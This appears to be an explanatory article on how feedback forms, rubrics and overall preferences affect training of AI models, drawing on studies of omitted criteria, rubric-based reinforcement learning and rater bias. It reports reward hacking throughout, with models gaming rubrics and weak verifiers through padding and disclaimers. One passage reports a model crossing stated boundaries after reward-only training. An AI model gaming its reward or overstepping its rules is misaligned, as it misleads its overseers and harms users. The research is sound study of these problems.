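| Score two answers, with an explanation | 41.75 |
| Score two answers, general guidelines and an explanation | 41.23 |
| Score two answers, list of questions and an explanation | 40.33 |

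The general guidelines only described what each score meant, such as "strong response with minor room for improvement". The checklist had four to seven yes-or-no questions written for each prompt, and the rater had to base its scores partly on how many received a yes. The assistant trained with the checklist did worst of the six. The researchers conclude that checklists restrict what a rater considers.

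The experiment doesn't isolate that explanation, though it is plausible. A much smaller model wrote the questions, so they may just have been poor. The difference from general guidelines with an explanation is also only 0.9 points. The tests mostly measure skill, so they can't show whether the list changed an assistant's values. Its questions could well have changed them, because the model that wrote them was told to focus on whether an answer "directly addresses user's specific request", which could favour answers that give a verdict on the job question.

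In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. They then trained models on the toxicity ratings, the emotional awareness ratings or both, and used another language model to score the results. Training on the toxicity ratings alone reduced toxicity by 0.243. Training on both reduced it by 0.159, about a third less. All three versions improved emotional awareness by similar amounts.

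The choice of attributes therefore changed the assistant, and adding a second one worsened results on the first. But every participant had used the same five scales, and the researchers chose which ratings to train on afterwards. Their comparison of rating scales has the same limitation. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity 22% more than training on yes-or-no ratings, but the researchers created the yes-or-no ratings by merging points on the five-point scale and dropping neutral answers. People who see only "yes" and "no" might answer differently.

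Two other experiments did change what people had in mind when they judged. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), a study of how to use raters' lived experience, 60 people went through an extra elicitation step and 44 did not. Those who did gave higher harm ratings, averaging 3.12 against 2.78, and their labels for the same item varied more. The step raised harm ratings among people with and without relevant experience. The study compared only ratings, so it doesn't show whether a model would learn the difference.

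In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on the reward function learned from people's judgments. Participants compared short clips of a car in a simple driving game, where moving lost points and collecting coins or reaching a goal earned them. A car collecting coins might have more points so far than one heading straight for the goal, even though the second car has made better decisions. The researchers tried to make participants judge by points or by decisions by showing them the relevant numbers, training them, or changing only the question.

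Displaying numbers and training people both moved preferences strongly towards the intended criterion. Changing the question also moved them, but the effect was significant only in some settings. The learning method produced better reward functions when preferences were closer to what it assumed. The researchers could judge this because they had set the game's points themselves, whereas offensive tweets and career advice have no such outside standard. However, a driving game is very different from an assistant's answers, and training people in one task did not carry over to a new one.

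To answer this directly, an experiment would need to randomly assign people to forms that list different considerations and then train an assistant on each group's ratings. None has done so yet. Kern and colleagues varied the layout of a screen but not the considerations it listed, and they trained classifiers rather than assistants. They could have compared lists, because the older collection had made annotators choose between "hateful" and "offensive". They considered that too restrictive and collected new labels, but did not compare models trained on the two versions. Research on training with incomplete rubrics covers only the later step, in which the scores affect the model.

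Such an experiment could use the question about leaving a stable job. One group of raters would score answers for accuracy, completeness and safety, and a second group would score those three criteria plus respect for the user's right to decide. The researchers would train a separate assistant on each group's ratings and count how often it told users what to do. They would also need a third group using the first group's form, to show how much two assistants differ when only the raters change.

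## What happens in training to a consideration the menu leaves out?

A model can improve on a consideration that its training never measures. Good answers tend to be good in several ways at once, so a listed criterion can partly stand in for a missing one. This stops working if training optimizes hard enough for the listed criteria, because the model then learns to give answers that do well on those criteria and badly on the missing ones.

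### How a listed criterion stands in for a missing one

Suppose the quality of an answer depends on two things:

quality = a × x₁ + b × x₂

For the question about leaving a stable job, let x₁ be how completely the answer covers the practical points and x₂ how well it respects the user's right to decide. Let a and b be how much x₁ and x₂ matter, respectively. The form lists only x₁, but raters also give an overall score that reflects both. A developer uses those overall scores to estimate how much completeness should count.

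Suppose raters give completeness (x₁) a weight of a and respect for the user's choice (x₂) a weight of b, but the menu leaves out x₂. In the rated answers, x₂ may rise by an average of d when x₁ rises by 1, perhaps because careful writers do both. An estimate that uses only x₁ can't separate the two, so it gives completeness a weight of a + b × d instead of a, an error called omitted-variable bias. If a and b are both 1 and d is 0.5, the weight is 1.5. The extra 0.5 comes from the value raters placed on respect for the user's choice, but it is counted as a preference for completeness. If complete answers tended to be pushy and d were −0.5, completeness would get a weight of only 0.5.

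It can occur whenever developers fit weights for listed attributes to people's overall choices, as NVIDIA did with the HelpSteer2 attributes. Developers who set a rubric's weights by hand make no such estimate, but the correlation still affects which answers are selected. If d is positive, choosing the most complete answers also selects answers that respect the user's choice more than average.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between a rubric's coverage, which is how many relevant aspects of quality it captures, and its ability to separate good answers from bad ones. Developers can measure the second by comparing the rubric's results with people's preferences. A rubric with poor coverage can still pass this check if the missing qualities appear alongside the listed ones in the test answers.

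*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes a similar problem with the people who state preferences. Their choices depend on their differing objectives, which developers usually can't observe. The researchers could control for this in their experiments because they knew each user's objectives. For real users, they suggest asking people to explain their choices, or inferring their objectives from background information and past behaviour.

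### Why optimisation breaks the link

The value of d describes the answers that people rated, but training produces different answers. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from CoinRun, a video game where the coin is always on the right. AI players can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin. Both strategies earn the same reward until someone moves the coin.

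The problem is worse when the listed and unlisted qualities compete. Suppose that

quality = √x₁ + √x₂, where x₁ + x₂ can be at most 10

Because of the square roots, each extra point of a quality adds less than the one before. The limit of 10 could represent how much a user is willing to read. The model starts with x₁ and x₂ both at 4, which leaves 2 points unused, and the reward counts only x₁. Suppose training raises x₁ by using the spare points first and then taking points from x₂.

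| Stage of training | x₁ (rewarded) | x₂ (not rewarded) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Spare points used up | 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| | 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The reward rises at every stage, while quality rises, falls back to where it started and then drops sharply. The best possible quality is 4.47, reached with 5 points each, so a developer who stopped at 6 and 4 would lose almost no quality by leaving x₂ off the list. But a developer who watched only the reward would have no reason to stop there.

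An incomplete list is more dangerous for a model that is already good. A model that began at 1 on both would have a quality of 2.00, so even the final 3.16 would be an improvement.

Some qualities need not compete with completeness in this way. Leaving a decision to the user, for example, takes only a few words. It is more likely to conflict with another criterion, such as one that rewards a clear recommendation.

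### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved when an incomplete objective must eventually do harm. They assume the following:

- A person cares about L attributes of the world. Their utility, meaning how good the world is for them, is continuous and strictly increases with each attribute.
- The attributes compete for limited resources. A continuous cost function strictly increases with each attribute and cannot exceed a fixed limit. Each attribute also has a minimum.
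- An AI system receives a fixed objective that is continuous and strictly increasing but depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L.
- The system keeps improving the world by this objective until it comes as close as possible to the highest achievable value.

Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every unlisted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a listed attribute, so the state would not be final. This is why x₂ ends at 0 in the example above.

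That alone doesn't make the person worse off. The main theorem requires that, for every utility level u, the set of achievable states of the world at least as good as u is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Optimising any incomplete objective of the kind described then eventually brings utility down to u or lower, provided that at least one unlisted attribute has a low enough minimum. A lower u may require a lower minimum. Conversely, without compactness, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete objective.

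Diminishing returns are the main way to meet the compactness condition. The condition holds if utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, if cost always rises at some minimum rate, and if the utility gained per unit of cost never increases and shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

The example with square roots has diminishing returns, but the loss is limited because x₂ can't go below 0. How much harm an omission can do therefore depends on how bad the missing attribute can get. The worst result of omitting brevity from the list may be an answer that nobody finishes reading, while someone could die if the list omits the safety of a drug dose.

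Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the objective includes only two of these. Whichever two the designer picks, optimisation eventually makes things worse than at the start.

Training a language model differs from the theorem's setting in that developers stop after a limited number of steps, often penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour, and can change the reward. The theorem gives a reason to expect trouble from prolonged training on a fixed list, but not an estimate of how soon.

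It also describes two remedies. The first is for the system to hold every unlisted attribute constant, so that any gain on a suitably chosen objective is a real gain, but this is hard for attributes that nobody has identified. The second is to revise the objective regularly so that it always contains the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, much as some developers update rubrics during training. This guarantees improvement only if the system changes the world slowly between revisions and doesn't waste resources.

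### A medical model that scored better and answered worse

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI looked for such losses by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions with rubrics from RubricHub. *Reward hacking* means raising a reward while moving away from what it was supposed to measure.

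A trained model could score well but answer badly either because the verifier makes mistakes or because the rubric is incomplete. To separate these causes, the researchers compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and had a panel of three leading models check both. With the weak verifier in medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong one, it stayed between 15% and 21%, so the verifier still made mistakes but the model did not increasingly exploit them.

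The panel then compared the original model to the medical model trained with the strong verifier. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7, on these prompts and on HealthBench questions, which the researchers did not use in training.

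| Quality | RubricHub, before | RubricHub, after | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Completeness improved, but conciseness, relevance and correctness declined. The declines were smaller on HealthBench, where the overall rating barely fell. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. That balance could explain why judges who had the rubrics and judges who didn't disagreed less often there, but it can't explain the smaller drop in ratings, because the rubrics weren't used in training or rating. The smaller drop probably came from HealthBench's questions.

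The judges without the rubric still had a menu, because their instructions listed the five specific qualities in the table. They also had to pay special attention to factual correctness and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That description of a bad answer matches the trained model's faults quite closely. The experiment therefore compares a detailed menu with a broad one. It could not have detected a loss of respect for the user's decisions, for example, because neither the five qualities nor their definitions include it.

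### What to include and what to avoid

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the losses came from the kinds of criteria in the rubrics. *Presence-based criteria* reward an answer for including something, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor. *Absence-based criteria* reward it for avoiding a fault, such as an invented fact. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, absence-based criteria carried 8.6%, and the rest was unclassified. Even HealthBench, which physicians wrote, was 76.1% presence-based.

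Training improved what the rubrics mostly rewarded. The share of presence-based criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. But the panel's safety rating for the model fell slightly, so the extra disclaimers apparently did little to make the answers safer.

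This imbalance is understandable, because designers can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer could mislead, ramble or sound too confident. Gunjal and colleagues similarly argue that a language model may struggle to write useful criteria that warn against pitfalls, because it would have to anticipate which mistakes the trained model will make.

Presence-based criteria also encourage length. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among answers to the same question from different stages of training, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The proportion of false claims was no higher, so the model seems to have made more errors mostly because it made more claims.

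A designer could write either a presence-based or an absence-based criterion about the user's right to decide. The presence-based version might be "States that the decision is the user's", which a stock phrase at the end of the answer would satisfy. The absence-based version might be "Does not pressure the user towards one option", which requires the verifier to judge the whole answer.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on rubrics with more absence-based criteria to see whether the losses disappeared, though they name this as a next step. They ran each configuration only once, although all four main runs lost overall quality. All the judges were models, which the researchers checked against medical and scientific experts on individual criteria but not on which answer was better overall.

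### The same criteria, combined differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers another explanation, that the fault lies in adding up the criteria. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions. They measured *coverage* (here, the score on HealthBench's question-specific rubrics) and *appropriateness* (the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, such as whether an answer makes an emergency referral clear). Training with the usual weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

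One test user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the question. One criterion was that advice to seek emergency care should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from getting that care.

A weighted sum gives a criterion the same credit however hard it is to meet, so a model that gets the crucial decision wrong can make up the points with easy additions. The researchers showed this before any training by editing the model's answers. Naming one more rubric item, without any analysis, raised the reward by an average of 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

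The proposed alternative, *ProRubric*, uses a language model to sort each rubric's requirements into two to five groups that match the main parts of the task. It rewrites each group as a short description ending in a failure clause, which names something that makes the answer fail that part. An answer gets the group's full weight only if it meets every requirement in the group and doesn't trigger the clause.

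One training prompt came from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned the prompt's 32 criteria into four groups, covering the emergency, the possible causes, the tests to expect and clear communication. An answer that presents the situation as non-urgent gets no credit for the emergency group, whatever else it includes.

The researchers compared several rewards, with three training runs for each.

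| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum answer length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original wording, in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original wording, with one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum, plus a criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
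| ProRubric, plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

ProRubric's failure clauses can add requirements, so it does not test only how criteria are combined. The all-or-nothing groups with the original wording are a cleaner test, and they recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. How criteria are combined therefore matters even when the list stays the same. Shorter answers recovered almost nothing, so length alone does not explain the loss.

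The last two rows test omission more directly. The added criterion is whether the answer addresses the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking. Adding it to the ordinary weighted sum recovered 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping the criteria did. The researchers don't count it as part of their method because it is so close to what the physicians' criteria measure. That closeness makes the result relevant to a designer who has left something out, because the model improved on the missing consideration once the reward included it. With both changes, the model still scored 11 points below where it started.

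Leaving out a consideration didn't always lower its score. The researchers also trained models for other subjects and scored all of them on four general criteria. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in everyday dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers could not fully explain the gain. Perhaps the qualities that make writing appropriate come with the ones its rubrics reward, as x₂ comes with x₁ when d is positive.

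Whether training appears to have made answers worse can also depend on the judge. Two judge models compared answers from the trained and untrained models without seeing a rubric. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, in 65.7% and 93.6% of the pairs with a clear winner. In science, one preferred it in 1.2% of such pairs and the other in 90.3%. The judge that favored the trained model's science answers seems to have given more weight to their extra detail than to their length, while the other did the opposite.

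### Listed but outweighed

A consideration can also be neglected when it is on the list. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's chat questions and tracked different kinds of criteria separately. The total rubric score kept rising while the score on the low-weighted conciseness criteria steadily fell. On Arena-Hard, a test in which another model compares chat answers, the trained model rose from 61.8 to a peak of 70.8, then averaged 67.4 late in training. Quality rose and then fell, as in the example with square roots, but stayed above its starting point.

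Their remedy sorts criteria into broad kinds, such as factual reliability and communication style. It compares the sampled answers within each kind and gives every kind equal weight. This raised the late average on Arena-Hard to 72.5. The gain was smaller in medicine, where the weights were already more even. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that rebalancing can't help with a quality the rubric has no criteria for.

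The method in *Rubric Dropout* ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step and scores all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining part. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then raises an answer's score only when that criterion is included.

The researchers trained models with a weaker judge and used a stronger one to check the results on new questions. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on medical questions in the ordinary way, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. Ignoring about half the criteria during training raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%. On science questions, that average rose from 50.4% to 57.4%, but the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 in ordinary training. Results for smaller models were mixed, and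 nearly all configurations had only one run.

In effect, this method trains the model on a different incomplete menu at each step. A listed consideration that is missing from one step soon returns, but the method can't restore one the designer never listed. The method can also remove too many criteria. With about 60% removed, the medical model did slightly worse than with ordinary training, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

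### Do other training stages protect unlisted values?

A developer might reply that the rubric is only one influence on a model. Pretraining has exposed the model to much considerate writing, and other stages have taught it to be safe and polite. If it already leaves personal decisions to users, the rubric may not need a criterion for that.

This is partly right, because the model learns nothing from a criterion that every sampled answer already meets. In the medical training that *RuACT* examined, 35.69% of the prompt-criterion pairs were of this kind.

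But a criterion that every answer meets still acts as a safeguard. Suppose a later answer tells the user to resign and scores well for being more decisive. If the rubric includes respect for the user's choice, that answer loses points. Without that criterion, training favours the more decisive answer.

Experiments support both sides. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) found that training with automatically checkable rewards could improve a model's reasoning without making it less safe. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) used tasks where crossing a stated boundary could earn more reward. With restricted permissions, the original model completed the task safely in 72.9% of attempts. After training that rewarded only task success, the figure fell to 25.0%, even though the model had been told the rules. When training also penalised violations, the figure rose to 91.7%, and the model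 did more useful work than before.

These results are compatible. Being unsafe doesn't help a model solve a mathematics problem, so rewarding correct solutions doesn't push it towards unsafe behaviour. Earlier training offers much less protection when breaking an unlisted rule increases the reward. The rubric experiments support this. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became less concise and less accurate in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, even though it had already been through instruction training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a larger model with 8 billion parameters also got worse, with its appropriateness score falling from 62.5 to 29.5.

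A penalty for drifting from the original model could offer more direct protection. Mahmoud and colleagues used a mild one, which did not prevent the losses. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested three strengths with the weighted sum. The two weaker penalties left appropriateness below 28. The strongest restored it to 49.3, but coverage was then 28.4, barely above the untrained model's 26.6. The penalty was more useful once the reward itself had improved. ProRubric with a moderate penalty reached 30.5 on coverage and 48.0 on appropriateness.

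Learning from examples worked better still. The same researchers trained a model to imitate answers supplied with RubricHub, each of which had the highest rubric score among six attempts, and the model's appropriateness rose to 66.3. Choosing the best of six ordinary answers optimises for the rubric much less than hundreds of rounds of training do, and a model that imitates a good answer can also pick up qualities that nobody listed. The comparison isn't exact, because the example answers may have been better than anything the small model could write.

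Developers could also repair the damage in a later stage of training, though these rubric experiments did not test that. The examples, raters or criteria used in that stage would need to provide some signal about the missing consideration.

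## Would asking only for an overall preference solve the problem?

A designer could avoid a criteria menu by asking raters only "Which answer is better?" A rater who prefers the second answer to the job question because the decision belongs to the user can then choose it. Nobody has to think of that reason in advance, set its weight or decide how many criteria to split it into. Raters can also consider things that are hard to put into words, and weigh them differently for each prompt.

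Overall judgments do reflect many aspects of a text. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score 900 texts, most of them written by language models, from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the same texts for ten types of error. Six types lowered the overall scores, and the other four were the rarest.

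Ghafouri and colleagues criticize current practice but accept that overall comparisons work reasonably well when raters understand the question alike, have stable views and use a form that doesn't distort them. These conditions are plausible when one answer is clearly better, but less so for the job question, where "better" could mean more informative to one rater, more supportive to another and easier to act on to a third.

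### The criteria raters use anyway

Raters without a list still apply criteria of their own, and when short of time they give more weight to whatever is easy to see. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, refusing a reasonable request lowered overall scores the most, while factual errors lowered them much less. A rater can spot a refusal at a glance but may have to search for a factual error.

Tone can hide such errors. In a second experiment, the researchers told models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, without telling the raters. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

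| Instruction to the model | Answers that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Answers that the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers noticed the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, even though those answers had the most. More assertive answers also got higher overall scores (correlation 0.68), although this may be because good answers sound more confident. On the job question, raters could prefer a firm "you should resign" partly because of its tone.

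The crowdworkers who missed the errors had a separate item for factual mistakes, so this is not an argument for lists. But that item let the researchers discover the problem, because they could check whether an answer marked as correct was correct. Nobody can check an overall score of 4 in the same way.

Newer studies find other influences on raters' choices. *Search Arena* (2025) studied a platform where users compare answers from AI systems that search the web. It found that citations made users more likely to prefer an answer, and that irrelevant citations helped almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29, respectively).

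Researchers comparing answers about scientific literature behaved differently. *SciArena* (2025) reports that they clearly preferred citations that supported the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of these comparisons and found that the researchers preferred more varied sources but fewer citations overall. The two platforms also had different questions and models, so expertise may not explain all of the difference. Still, the choice of raters matters more when a developer drops the fixed list and asks only for an overall preference, because the raters then use their own criteria.

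Length has a similar influence. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 PRISM participants, whose earlier survey didn't cover what length they preferred. Of twelve text features, length had the strongest association with ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer averaged 5.6 points higher out of 100, after accounting for the other features and for which model wrote the answer. Longer answers may have deserved some of those points, since they can contain more useful information.

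Raters don't always favour flattery, though critics of overall preferences often assume they do. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared three collections of human choices. In two, people often preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, but in the third they often preferred the one that agreed less. Some of the users' claims were valid, so agreeing with them was appropriate. The votes alone don't show whether a rater rewarded agreement because it was right or because it was pleasant.

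Developers can try to remove a known bias afterwards, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias redirects training towards others. It cites research in which two ways of reducing the influence of length on a reward model both made the model less accurate overall, and its failures more than doubled on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. To correct such a bias well, a developer needs to know when raters want detail and when length merely impresses them, but the raters' choices don't show this.

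A clearer display can help raters compare answers without giving them criteria. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that breaks each answer into short claims and links similar ones. In a study with 160 people, the interface raised agreement with existing preference labels by about 5% and added 18 seconds per comparison. But it isn't suited to judging tone or style, and whether an answer pressures the user depends partly on tone. The software also fades claims it rates as less relevant to the question. It could fade "the decision is yours", which would discourage raters from considering autonomy even without a list of criteria.

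Adding an overall question to an existing form doesn't fully remove the list's influence on raters either. Hosking and colleagues also collected overall scores from the people who had checked for errors. For almost every type of error, these scores followed the error marks more closely than did the scores from people who had never seen the list. This makes it more likely that the yes/no items on the InstructGPT form influenced the contractors' rankings. Asking for the overall preference first would help with the first answer, but raters would remember the list when judging the next one. Having separate groups check for errors and give overall scores, as Hosking and colleagues did, avoids this.

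### What a reward model learns from hidden criteria

Suppose some raters judge the job answers by how clear the recommendation is and others by how well the answer respects the user's choice. If the form records only which answer each rater preferred, the reward model has to combine the two criteria without any record that raters used different ones.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves how the standard method does this. In the paper, *hidden context* means anything that affects people's choices but isn't available to the reward model, such as their criteria, their income or the instructions they followed. With unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others.

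The following example uses invented numbers. The first two columns of figures show how much each group of raters values an answer, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Answer | Raters who want clear advice (60%) | Raters who want the choice left open (40%) | Average value | Comparisons won, first two answers only | Comparisons won, all three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to resign | 6 | 0 | 3.6 | 60% | 60% |
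| Covers the practical points and leaves the choice open | 5 | 10 | 7.0 | 40% | 70% |
| "It depends" | 1 | 5 | 2.6 | – | 20% |

If raters compare only the first two answers, 60% slightly prefer the advice to resign and 40% strongly prefer the balanced answer. Their choices don't record how strong these preferences are, so the reward model learns to score the advice to resign higher, even though the balanced answer has almost twice the average value.

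Adding the reply "It depends" to the comparisons reverses the ranking, even though no rater's opinion has changed. Every rater prefers the balanced answer to "It depends", which gives the balanced answer some easy wins. Overall preferences therefore have a similar problem to the splitting effect, since the result depends on which answers a developer chooses to compare.

The method ranks answers by average value when hidden influences act like noise that affects every answer in the same way. Raters' tiredness or distraction might act like this, but differences in their criteria don't, because each rater's criteria favour particular answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many there are.

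Fitting a model to numerical scores with least squares would recover the average value. But this gives people with extreme views more influence, which the researchers warn could be dangerous.

Researchers tested the effect of hidden criteria on an Anthropic dataset in which raters had chosen the more helpful answer in one half and the more harmless one in the other. They trained a reward model on each half and another on both halves combined, with no label showing which criterion the raters had used. All three models then scored pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25.1% for the one trained on both.

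In this case the developer knows that there were two criteria and could have kept them apart. When raters read the same instruction differently, there may be no record of which criterion each rater used. As a partial remedy, the researchers trained models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one. A wide range suggests that raters applied different criteria. Judging answers by the low end of the range cut one model's preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary prompts. However, the range only shows that raters probably disagreed. For the job question, the cause could be autonomy, tone or length.

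### When named criteria help

Outsiders can read and dispute a written list, and its designer can then correct it. An omission is much harder to find in ten thousand votes, although software can try to infer criteria from them.

Clear instructions may also improve the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models improved substantially when trained on well-structured, verified preferences collected under clear protocols. Verifying the preferences may have helped as much as the protocols did.

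Listing more criteria doesn't always improve a reward model, even when the extra ratings are free. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) used about 5,000 AI-generated images that people had rated for overall satisfaction. They trained one reward model directly on these ratings. Other models first predicted 4, 8 or 12 attributes, such as whether an image was photorealistic or matched the objects in the prompt, and combined them into an overall score.

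The model trained directly on overall ratings predicted people's ratings best. Its advantage was even greater for a fixed budget, because the researchers assumed that a rating of each attribute would cost as much to collect as an overall rating. In a separate test, people took an average of 53 seconds to say which of two images they preferred overall, while their average times for eight individual attributes totaled 186 seconds.

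One possible reason is that the attributes left out something people cared about. The models that used attributes were also trained on people's overall ratings, but they calculated each score from the attributes alone, so anything the attributes missed couldn't affect the result. The same is true of a consideration left off a feedback form.

Other explanations are that an AI model supplied the attribute scores, which may not match what people would have said, and that the researchers combined the attributes in a simple way. The practical difference may also be small. When people compared images picked by the two kinds of reward model, they preferred each kind about a quarter of the time and were unsure about half the time.

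To test whether the choice of attributes matters, Collins and colleagues invented a standard of quality based on three attributes: whether an image was photorealistic, visually compelling or chaotic. A reward model that used these three attributes did better than one trained only on overall preferences. Adding more attributes helped little, and a model that used only the wrong ones did much worse.

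Named criteria therefore help most when the designer already knows what matters. That is realistic for a tool that checks whether a summary contains the right figures, but less so for one that evaluates career advice. The experiments used images, and the second relied on an artificial standard, so these effects could be much larger or smaller for written answers.

### Asking raters what they liked and why

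Free text is a compromise between a fixed list and an overall preference, because raters can give reasons that nobody listed. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants who had asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in later ratings. The relative importance they gave the seven qualities in the survey didn't predict this, so the comments contained information missing from the list.

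In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had four annotators compare pairs of answers based on restaurant reviews, news stories, encyclopedia articles and research papers. The annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked, gave reasons, and chose the better answer. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages per answer but only 0.5 liked ones.

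The researchers then had the model that wrote the answers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fix the disliked passages one at a time. Each fix produced a pair of answers, before and after, and they trained the model to prefer the later one. They got 1,303 pairs from 277 answers. They compared several versions of the model using Elo scores, which are higher for models that win more comparisons. Human judges made 263 comparisons.

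| Training | Elo score from human judges |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| Overall preferences between two original answers | 1465 |
| Original answer and a version with the first disliked passage fixed | 1525 |
| Original answer and a version with every disliked passage fixed | 1612 |
| Each successive fix | 1634 |

On the usual Elo scale, the gap between 1634 and 1465 means the higher-rated side wins about 73% of comparisons. The full procedure took annotators 455 seconds per pair of answers, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds they took just to choose the better answer. They apparently spent most of the time reading and thinking, which both tasks require.

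The result supports collecting more than a vote, but it doesn't show that the reasons people gave caused the improvement. The successful versions learned from rewritten answers, while the version trained on overall preferences used only original ones. The researchers did not test whether the model could have made equally good fixes from the highlights alone. The size of the gap in the human comparisons is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 4 to 247 points. An AI judge, which made many more comparisons, found a larger and clearer gap.

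Raters may also not know the real reasons for their preferences. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between two answers and explain their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People missed 91% of these swaps, and many then defended the answer they had rejected. One participant chose a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate" although it contained obvious errors.

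The experiment doesn't show that people invent their reasons when nobody deceives them. Some participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice even though they hadn't reported the swap. But a convincing explanation is weak evidence of what caused a choice. Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before they commit to an answer. Raters might then overlook anything they hadn't thought to state.

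### Someone still has to code the comments

A developer who collects thousands of comments must make them usable for training, usually by sorting them into categories, as researchers do with answers to open survey questions. A rater on the job question might write "too pushy", "it's my life" or "I wanted to think it through". Someone then has to decide whether these are complaints about tone, about helpfulness or about the user's right to decide. These categories are also a fixed list, but they are applied later and the rater doesn't see them.

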